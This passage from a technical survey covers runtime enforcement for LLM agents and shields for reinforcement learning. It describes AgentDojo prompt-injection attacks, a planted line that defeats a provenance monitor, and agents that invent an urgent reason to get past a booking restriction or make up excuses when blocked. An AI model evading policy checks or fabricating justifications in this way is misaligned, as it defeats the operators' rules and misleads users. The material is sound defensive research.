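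A replay of recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models gave a less favourable result. The rules rarely flagged a safe run, but they caught only about 75% of the unsafe ones. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the misses to gaps in the rules rather than to errors in evaluating the predicates.

ContrAgent was also tested on replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. ContrAgent treats a value as untrusted if it appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request. It then blocks calls that would, for example, send money to an untrusted recipient who is not on the task's list of legitimate targets.

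The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The rules in the last row came from recordings of the same attacks used in the test, so that row doesn't show how ContrAgent would handle new attacks.

| Rules | 22 models together | GPT-4o, main attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 47.7% |
| Written without knowledge of the attacks | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| Mined from the tested attacks | 1.7% | 0.8% |

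The middle row is the fairer measure, but its rules still take their list of legitimate targets from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which a deployed system wouldn't have. These rules wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless behaviour. For GPT-4o, a defence that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools let fewer attacks through (6.8%) with the same share of harmless tasks completed. However, it added about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for ContrAgent. The replay counts every blocked attack as stopped, although a live agent might have tried something else.

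Xiao and Liu, two of the three authors, are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and the code started from that company's open-source enforcement software.

### Regenerating a forbidden call

An enforcer can also intervene while the model is still writing the call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which combines a rule language with control over the model's output. The language has five basic forms, where P and Q are tools and φ and ψ are conditions on their arguments:

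| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) | If the agent calls P with φ true, it must have called Q earlier with ψ true. |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | If the agent calls P with φ true, it must call Q later with ψ true. |
| Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ) | The run must contain a call to P with φ true, followed by a call to Q with ψ true. |
| Forall(P, φ) | φ is true in every call to P. |
| Exists(P, φ) | φ is true in at least one call to P. |

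Conditions can link the arguments of two calls. For example, one rule requires the agent to open a file before reading that same file. A "before" rule can also refer to the earlier call's result and to records that the agent hasn't looked up. In an online shop, for instance, the agent may retrieve an order only after a successful identity check has identified the customer who owns that order.

Agent-C translates the rules and the trace, including the proposed call, into first-order logic. It then uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules. If Z3 confirms that one exists, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model produce another.

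How Agent-C corrects a faulty output depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, it can delete only the faulty part and continue from there. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to submit the whole prompt again. In a test with the small open model Qwen3-8B, resubmitting the prompt took about 70% more output on shop tasks than deleting the faulty part, and the model completed fewer of them. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error instead of a tool call and lets the model try again with that information.

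Kamath and colleagues prove that an accepted call never makes the rules impossible to satisfy and that every run that ends normally complies with them. But a run can end with an error status while an "after" obligation is still open, so Agent-C, like ContrAgent, can't make the agent finish. Like a three-valued monitor, the solver accepts a call if any continuation satisfies the rules, even one that depends on a tool returning a favorable result.

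The tests used τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. Conformance is the share of runs without a violation. Utility is the share in which the agent completes the task without a violation. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. Harm is the share of these attempts that succeeded. Each cell shows the result without Agent-C, then with it.

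| Model and domain | Conformance | Utility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 12% → 0% |
| GPT-5, shop | 92% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 4% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2% → 0% |

The perfect conformance follows from the method, as long as the formal rules match the written policy. The utility figures are more informative, because they show that the restrictions didn't stop the agents from doing their work. The gains in utility are small, and may come partly from how utility is defined, since a task completed in violation of the policy counts as a failure.

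In one adversarial task, a customer insisted on a PayPal refund for an order paid by credit card. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt and still attempted the PayPal refund. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human employee.

### The comparison with AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026) presents a simpler rule language, in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent starts a payment and the amount exceeds a threshold, the enforcer prompts the user to confirm it. The response can also make the agent re-examine its behaviour. The language also applies beyond software tools. In one test, its rules kept autonomous vehicles from breaking traffic laws in five of eight scenarios.

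Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether a call follows a written policy. They used only open Qwen3 models for this comparison, so it doesn't show how AgentSpec performs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. The results for the largest of the three, with 32 billion parameters, were:

| Safeguard | Shop: conformance | Shop: utility | Airline: conformance | Airline: utility |
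|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |

AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C but failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. Part of the difference probably comes from Agent-C's ability to look up records, such as who owns an order. The rules may also matter, because Agent-C's developers wrote the rules for both systems. Across both domains, tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 without a safeguard.

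### Telling the agent what to do next

An agent that is told only that a call is forbidden may try it again. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) ran an airline-booking task in which the user asked for business class but the rules allowed only economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 of these the agent never booked a flight. In another task, DynaGuard rejected 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it had misread the policy.

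The MENTOR system adapts the strategy templates described earlier to tool calls. A language model first translates a company's manual into LTL formulas and separate constraints on tool arguments. A program then turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses tools and the environment chooses their results. This requires knowing only which kinds of results the rules distinguish. In each state, the template marks tools that would make a violation unavoidable and tools that bring the agent closer to finishing.

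Suppose the manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only for an urgent reason when economy is full. A user wants to travel from Toronto to Chicago in business class. If the agent tries to book before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the check. The distance is 700 kilometres, so flying is allowed. If the agent then requests business class, a solver finds arguments that satisfy the constraints, and MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy.

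Without a shield, agents in a similar test task often invented an urgent business reason to get past the restriction. MENTOR takes the reason from the user's original request, so a reason the agent invents has no effect.

MENTOR also treats ending the session as an action and blocks it while a task remains unfinished. This enforces obligations that ContrAgent can only report, although in the main tests MENTOR let the agent stop after 25 calls even if obligations were still open. Its game covers tools but not their arguments, so the argument constraints could rule out every call that the game permits. MENTOR also relies on a language model at runtime to turn the user's request and free-text results into facts that the rules can use, and that model can make mistakes.

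The tests included newer models than those used with Agent-C. The table shows the percentage of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts, alone and with MENTOR.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 → 77 | 64 → 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 → 63 | 58 → 72 |
| Retail | 21 → 40 | 23 → 26 |
| Airline | 34 → 61 | 55 → 64 |

Each domain has only 43 to 57 tasks, and the standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The same four researchers created this benchmark. On bank tasks from SOPBench, MENTOR raised the open model Qwen3.6 from 82% to 90% and the much weaker Llama 3.1 from 0% to 76%.

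Weak models don't always follow written advice, so with open models MENTOR can adjust probabilities as the original strategy templates do, but for pieces of text. It rules out text that could only become a forbidden tool's name and favours text that would continue a useful call. On the benchmark in the table, this worked better than written advice for Llama 3.1 but usually worse for stronger models.

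### Robots that plan with language models

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) applies temporal-logic constraints to robots whose actions a language model selects. The model, GPT-4 in the experiments, proposes one action at a time. A separate module tracks the robot's state and removes actions that would violate a constraint. It explains the violation to the model, which proposes another action. The experiments compared this system with the same model without constraints and with a version that received the constraints in its prompt and had to reason about them itself.

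Such a robot chooses from a list of available actions, so the module doesn't have to handle an unlimited range of arguments. But an action such as "go to the kitchen" leaves the detailed movement to another controller, which may need its own safety filter.

### Is temporal logic necessary?

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language in the verification of language-model agents, but most practical rules may not need it. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them. Only 5 of those 93 needed temporal logic or tracking of how information flows between calls. Most of the others needed only a check before a call runs, such as whether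 the customer cancelling a ticket owns it.

Hong and colleagues then added these checks to the agents' tools. Without the checks, GPT-4o broke an enforceable rule in 52% of runs on the airline tasks, and GPT-5 in 20%. The checks prevented all such violations, and the success rate rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5. The increases on these 50 tasks weren't statistically significant, but there was no sign that the checks made the agents less useful.

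The sample covers only three kinds of agent, and language models wrote the medical requirements. It also contains few long procedures, which are the main subject of MENTOR. Even so, a designer can reasonably start with simple checks and use temporal logic for rules about order, deadlines and unfinished obligations.

Temporal rules also need a trace that records the relevant events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recorded AgentDojo runs. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules flagged 70% of successful attacks but also 29% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97% of the attacks and 79% of the harmless runs.

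The recordings contain no approvals, so each rule flagged every risky action it covered, and a list of forbidden words would have performed equally well. ContrAgent's much lower false-alarm rate on the same benchmark is probably due more to its list of legitimate targets than to its logic.

Kekatos and colleagues got better results with rules that consider where a value, such as a payee's account, came from. But the monitor infers the source from text that an attacker can write to. One planted line defeated a simple version of the check in at least 94% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each value to the specific lookup that produced it stopped the attack without increasing false alarms.

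### What tool-call checks miss

An agent can reach a wrong outcome through calls that the rules permit. The refund rule limits each refund to $42, so an agent could pay out $80 as two refunds of $40. A limit on the number of refunds would prevent this, but only if the designer thinks to add it. The rule also doesn't ensure that the customer deserves a refund. On AgentDojo, 18% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed led the agent to make a harmful call with legitimate-looking arguments.

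The other 82% involved no malicious call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it include the attacker's content in its reply. An enforcer that checks only tool calls can't stop an agent from insulting a customer, giving dangerous advice or falsely reporting that it has issued a refund.

Hong and colleagues found that fixed checks generally couldn't handle requirements about tone, invented information and common sense. For example, under one rule, the agent shouldn't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to interpret what counts as asking. A program that accepted only the exact reply "compensation" would reject most genuine requests. Such rules may need a second language model as a judge, which can't guarantee that the agent will follow them.

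Blocking an agent's calls can affect what it writes. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) tested only GPT-4o and found that the agent sometimes invented excuses when it had no permitted way to help. A designer can make this less likely by always allowing the agent to explain the restriction or transfer the user to a person.

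## What happens when the model, the observations or the specification is wrong?

An enforcer's guarantees hold only if the environment behaves as the model allows, the enforcer receives the right state in time, and the formula expresses what the designer wants. Researchers have found ways to relax each condition, but each method makes its own assumptions.

### Why an enforcer needs some prior knowledge

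Suppose the car is at (2, 2) on the dry road and has two unlabelled pedals, one that brakes and one that accelerates. Braking is the only way to avoid the wall. An enforcer without any information about the pedals has to guess, and if it chooses either pedal with equal probability, the car crashes half the time. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because both ways of wiring the pedals produce the same observations until the first press, and a wrong first press makes the crash unavoidable.

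No enforcer can guarantee the safety of a completely unknown system from its first step. For example, testing a car's pedals far from a wall could be safe, but an enforcer can allow the test only if it already has a limit on how far one press can move the car. The enforcer needs data from earlier runs, a simulator, limits on what the system can do, or a backup controller that is known to work.

### Learning probabilities from samples

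Such knowledge can come from sampled transitions. The simplest method estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency and builds an ordinary probabilistic shield from the estimates. With few samples, the estimates for transitions to unsafe states can be too low, which makes the shield too permissive.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues compute an interval for each transition probability instead. This gives a **robust MDP**, in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses transition probabilities within the intervals.

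If the car slips in 10 of 100 samples on the slippery road, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a slip is about 0.049 to 0.176. With 100 slips in 1,000 samples, it is 0.082 to 0.120. Holding the speed at (5, 2) causes a crash only if the car slips twice, and the true risk of that is 0.01. The upper bound on that risk is 0.176², or about 0.031, after 100 samples and about 0.014 after 1,000.

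To build the shield, a program first computes a value β(s) for every state, which is the lowest risk the agent can achieve from there against the worst probabilities in the intervals:

- β(s) = 1 if the specification has been violated
- otherwise, β(s) = the minimum over actions a of the maximum over permitted probabilities P of Σ P(s′) · β(s′)

As in *ProSh*, the shield avoids the impossibility theorem by having the agent divide a risk budget among the possible next states. The budget starts at p, the highest acceptable probability of a violation. Each next state's budget must be at least that state's β, and here the average of these budgets must stay within the current budget even under the worst permitted probabilities. The agent may also choose its action at random. With p = 0.02 at (5, 2), the shield built from 100 samples lets the agent hold its speed with a probability of at most about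 0.64, while the one built from 1,000 samples always lets it hold its speed.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it allows keeps the risk within p for all probabilities in the intervals. It is also optimal, because any policy that is safe for the whole robust MDP has an allowed counterpart that earns as much reward. If β is only approximate, the counterpart may earn slightly less. If the shield works on a simplified version of the environment, the optimality proof also requires that the simplified history always determine the real one.

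Both results hold for the real system if its true probabilities lie within the intervals. The experiments required 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct at once. In a model with 1,000 transitions, each interval then needs a confidence of about 99.995%. The 95% applies to the data collection, not to individual runs, so if the samples are misleading, the shield may allow too much risk in every run.

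Samples also can't prove that a transition is impossible. If the brakes fail once in a thousand uses, 500 tests will show no failure about 61% of the time. The designer has to know which transitions exist or assume that every transition has at least some minimum probability. At 95% confidence, ruling out an overlooked transition takes about 370 samples if this minimum is 0.01, and about 3,700 if it is 0.001. A designer who assumes 0.01 may miss the brake failure, because its probability is only 0.001.

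The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few or moderate numbers of samples, shields based on simple frequency estimates often missed the required level of safety, although their agents frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields always met it, but were very cautious when samples were few. As samples increased, their results approached those of a shield with exact probabilities. Safety was measured over 15 episodes per configuration and three random seeds. That is too few to detect rare violations, so the theorem is better evidence of safety than the tests.

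In one version of Pac-Man, no shield was possible with the smallest samples, because even the safest policy could exceed the risk limit for some probabilities in the intervals. If the designer knows which transitions exist, a shield can start without samples. Every interval then runs from 0 to 1, and the shield is the same as the worst-case shield.

The method samples every action in every state, including dangerous ones, so in practice it needs a simulator. An error in the simulator affects the intervals but does not widen them.

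### Improving the bounds during the run

An enforcer can also start with cautious bounds on unknown quantities and tighten them as it collects observations. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language for such shields. The designer lists the known constants, the unknown quantities, the assumptions about both, and a set of bounds on the unknowns. The runtime controller takes these bounds as parameters, and a separate inference module updates them from observations. The safety constraint can't contain the parameters, because what counts as safe must not change as knowledge improves.

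For the car in continuous time, the unknown could be the braking power b, initially assumed to be at least 3 m/s². The controller then reserves v²/(2 · 3) metres for stopping, or 16.7 metres at 10 m/s. If measurements show b is at least 3.8 m/s², the distance falls to 13.2 metres. A proof that covers every valid bound doesn't have to be redone when the bound changes. Updating a parameter is also much less work than recomputing a safe set on a grid, which Fisac and colleagues do for their drones.

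The initial bound still has to be correct. If the brakes provide only 2 m/s², the car may hit the wall before the first useful measurement. The quantity must also behave as the designer assumed. If the proof treats b as constant but brakes weaken as they heat up, a bound measured on cold brakes will overstate the braking available from hot ones.

### Repairing a broken assumption

Changing a number isn't enough if an assumption has the wrong form, such as "these two events never happen together". Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite the assumptions themselves at runtime. They use **GR(1)**, short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form

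(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ G F J₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Jₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ G F K₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Kₙ).

The left side contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side the guarantees that the system must provide. On each side, θ describes the start, ρ restricts how one step may follow another, and the remaining conditions must become true again and again. Solving the game for such a formula takes polynomial time in the number of game states, which can itself be exponential in the number of variables. Synthesis for full LTL, by contrast, is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

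The formula is an implication, so if an assumption is broken, the formula is true whatever the system does. The shield then guarantees nothing, and its behaviour is undefined.

The main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding but could ignite methane. The specification has two guarantees and two assumptions:

- If the water is high, the pump runs at the next step: G(highwater → X pump).
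- If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step: G(methane → X ¬pump).
- After two consecutive steps of pumping, the water is no longer high.
- High water and methane never occur together: G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane).

When both do occur together, the guarantees require the pump to be on and off at the same step. The repair then proceeds as follows:

1. A monitor detects the broken assumption and pauses the agent.
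2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit the observed trace. Here, it drops the last one.
3. A synthesis program checks whether the system can still provide both guarantees. It can't, and the program returns a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation.
4. The learning program uses the counter-strategy to weaken a guarantee. The first one becomes G(highwater ∧ ¬methane → X pump).
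5. The synthesis program computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

The logic would also permit weakening the methane rule in step 4. The repair keeps that rule intact because an explosion is worse than a flood, a judgement about the mine that the formulas don't contain. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new specification is realizable, fits the observed trace and is no stricter than the old one, but these properties don't ensure that the original guarantees survive. After the repair, the mine may flood while there is methane.

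They also tested a version that requires high water to clear eventually. No shield can ensure this if methane may stay forever, so they added the assumption that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row. This is a liveness assumption, so the most a monitor can do is warn when no such period has occurred for a long time.

### How the repaired shields performed

In the experiment, agents trained in a mine where the assumption held, then ran in one where it could fail. The reward penalizes pumping costs and high water, so less negative values are better. Compliance is the share of runs that followed the repaired rules.

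| Controller | Reward after the change | Compliance after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

The agent earned only slightly less reward with the adaptive shield than with the original one, and it did much better than the fixed controller that followed the same repaired rules. Two methods that train agents under a constraint instead of shielding them complied fully during training but in only about 1% of runs after the change. The comparison favours the adaptive shield in one respect, because the other shields were never given the repaired rules. The study doesn't include a learning agent whose shield used the repaired rules from the start of this task.

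A second experiment used the Atari game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine that must never run out of oxygen. The original model assumes that each step under water uses one unit of oxygen, but in the test, consumption doubled once 48 units were left. The repaired specification kept the oxygen rule and dropped the goals of rescuing divers at two depths. Shields built on the original model failed almost completely. The adaptive shield and the shield that had the correct rules from the start both kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every run.

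The timing of the change made this possible. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, and the maximum depth is 92, so surfacing takes at most 23 steps, which use 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate. If consumption had doubled when the submarine was at the maximum depth with 30 units of oxygen left, a state that is safe in the original model, it would have run out of oxygen after rising 60 units, whatever the repair.

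A repair begins only after an assumption has failed, so it helps only if the system still has a safe way to continue. Georgescu and colleagues note that the repair loop can be slow for large specifications, and a moving car can't pause while the loop runs.

### Acting safely without knowing the state

Even a correct model is of limited use if the agent can't observe which state it is in. A **partially observable MDP** adds observations to an MDP, and several states can produce the same observation. Carr and colleagues use a shield that tracks the belief support, the set of states the agent could be in given its observations and actions so far. After each action, the shield replaces every state in the set with its possible successors, then removes the successors that don't fit the new observation.

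Suppose the car is at (5, 2) on the dry road, but its sensor reports only that the distance is between 3 and 5. Holding the speed would be safe at distances 4 and 5 but not at 3, so the shield allows only braking. Based on the report, the car could then be at distance 2, 3 or 4, with speed 1. If the sensor gives the same report again, the shield can rule out 2.

A shield that can't observe the exact state has to plan with the set of states the agent might be in. Each of these states may be safe on its own even though no single action is safe in all of them. Suppose a robot must leave a room through one of two doors, one of which leads to a trap. The robot could leave safely if it knew which door was safe, but without that information either choice might lead to the trap. The shield therefore has to keep the agent away from such rooms unless it can first find out which door is safe.

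A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, and deciding whether a safe policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. The shields in the experiments were still quick to compute, because a satisfiability solver searches for suitable sets without listing them all. Computation times ranged from 2 seconds for a maze with 37 states to 167 seconds for a model with 5,976 states.

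If the specification only requires avoiding certain states, a conservative model, which may include transitions that don't exist in reality, is enough, as it is for other worst-case shields. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the model's transitions must be exactly right, because the model's only route to the goal might depend on a transition that doesn't exist.

Giving an agent the belief support without a shield didn't make it safe. In the maze, one trained agent estimated that moving south was worth 784, compared with 733 for west, the next best option. South was a good move from some of the agent's possible positions but risky from others, and after two such moves the agent hit a trap. A shield would have blocked the risky move.

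When a shield blocks an agent because of missing information, the agent may be able to get that information. In one task, the agent must escape from a faster robot and can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked the moves south and east, and the agent scanned, which can shrink the set of states it might be in. But a shield's caution can also slow the agent down. In a refuelling task with very short episodes, the shielded agent kept turning back to recharge and didn't reach its goal, while an unshielded agent often reached it by risking an empty battery.

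### Observations that arrive late

Sensors, computers and networks take time, so an enforcer may receive a state that is out of date. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* develops shields for a known maximum delay. The shield uses the latest observation and the agent's actions since then to work out every state the system could now be in.

On the slippery road, suppose the latest observation is (8, 2), one step old, and the car has since held its speed. The car is now at (6, 2), or at (5, 2) if it slipped. Holding speed again would be allowed at (6, 2) but not at (5, 2), and the shield cannot tell which state the car is in, so it allows only braking. On the dry road, the delay would make no difference, because the old state and the agent's own actions determine the current state exactly. Delay restricts the agent only when the environment can do something unexpected in the meantime.

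The program computes the shield for a delay of δ steps from the one for δ − 1. For each observed state and list of recent actions, it considers every observation that could come next and allows only the actions that the shield for δ − 1 permits in all cases. The work grows exponentially with the number of remembered actions. With three possible actions and a delay of three steps, the shield needs 27 entries for each observed state.

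One experiment had a robot collect treasures in a grid while avoiding a child who chased it. Two others took place in the driving simulator CARLA, where a car had to avoid another car at an intersection or pedestrians at a crosswalk. Each step in CARLA lasted half a second.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: treasures collected in 2,000 steps | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
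| Grid: interventions by the pre-shield | 117 | 150 | 160 | 182 |
| Intersection: time to compute the shield | 1.5 s | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |
| Crosswalk: time to compute the shield | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |

With a delay of three steps, post-shields intervened about 122 times, a third less often than the pre-shield, but the robot collected slightly fewer treasures with them. Post-shields selected replacement actions by one of two rules, favoring either states far from danger or states that stay safe under long delays. The two rules led to the same action in most states, although the thesis proves that they can differ by any amount.

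In CARLA, the shields prevented all collisions, and they braked earlier when the delay was longer. The model overestimated the cars' acceleration and underestimated their braking to account for the difference between the discrete model and the simulator's continuous motion. Even so, the system occasionally entered states where the shield had no valid action. These episodes ended without a collision, but the proof doesn't cover them.

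### When perception is wrong

A shield usually chooses actions based on symbols, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "oxygen at 48", that another program extracts from camera images. If that program misses a pedestrian, the shield treats the road as empty and may allow the car to accelerate because that is safe in the state it received. Checking the action can't reveal the mistake.

Tracking sets of states doesn't solve this problem by itself, because it relies on each observation being possible in the true state. If the car is 5 cells from the wall and a faulty sensor reports a distance of at least 8, the shield removes the true distance from the set and bases later calculations on the wrong states.

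The designer can include sensor errors in the model. If a car's distance reading may be off by one cell, a reading of 5 means the true distance is 4, 5 or 6, and the shield allows only actions that are safe at all three distances. This works for small, bounded errors. But if a detector can miss a pedestrian at any time and for any length of time, an empty image never rules one out. A worst-case shield would then have to restrict the car as if someone might always be in front of it.

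A probabilistic shield can tolerate rare errors, but its result depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 1% of images. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing someone in three consecutive images would be one in a million. But the detector may miss a person in dark clothing at night in all three, so the chance could be close to 1%.

A perception system can also miss whole classes of objects, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues where obstacles fitted between two lidar beams. Testing the detector and adding other types of sensors can make such failures less likely, but neither is part of the proof about the shield.

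### Errors in the specification

An enforcer with a perfect model and perfect sensors still enforces only what the designer wrote down. The rule G(d > 0) keeps the car from hitting the wall but allows it to stop on a railway crossing. A program can't identify a missing rule from the formula alone, because an incomplete specification can still be consistent. Such gaps explain most of the unsafe runs that ContrAgent's rules missed.

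Contradictory rules are easier to find, provided the check takes the environment into account. A search for one valid trace, like ContrAgent's check, finds no problem with the mine pump's rules, because there are valid traces in which high water and methane never occur together. A realizability check covers every behavior the environment is assumed capable of, so it finds the conflict before deployment unless the designer wrongly assumes that the two never occur together.

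Errors can also arise when a language model translates written policies into formulas. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the policy of an online shop. The generated rules differed from the hand-written ones, mainly by adding unnecessary checks. With the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent, both sets of rules gave 100% conformance and 42% utility. This is encouraging, but it covers only one policy and one agent. It also doesn't measure how often translated rules are wrong, because two specifications can give the same results on every test task and still differ in situations the tasks don't include.

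Another option is to learn the specification from examples of good and bad behaviour. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents GR1Mine, a program that starts with very small GR(1) formulas and gradually enlarges them until one separates the good traces from the bad. Because the program distinguishes assumptions from guarantees, its results are more likely to be usable for synthesis. The paper compares GR1Mine with ATLAS, a general tool for learning LTL formulas, using 20 good and 20 bad traces per task and a three-minute limit.

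| Original specifications | GR1Mine: formulas found | ATLAS: formulas found | ATLAS: unrealizable formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in GR(1) form | 60 | 33 | 3 |
| 60 in other forms | 38 | 18 | 9 |

Of the 51 formulas from ATLAS, 12 were unrealizable and therefore impossible to enforce, while all of GR1Mine's formulas were realizable. But the table counts formulas that fit the 40 examples, and these may not match the original specification. Kouteili and colleagues describe a developer who expects to learn "every a is eventually followed by b" and instead gets "a is true or b is false at the first step", because this shorter formula also separates the examples. An enforcer that correctly applied the shorter formula would allow an a that is never followed by b.
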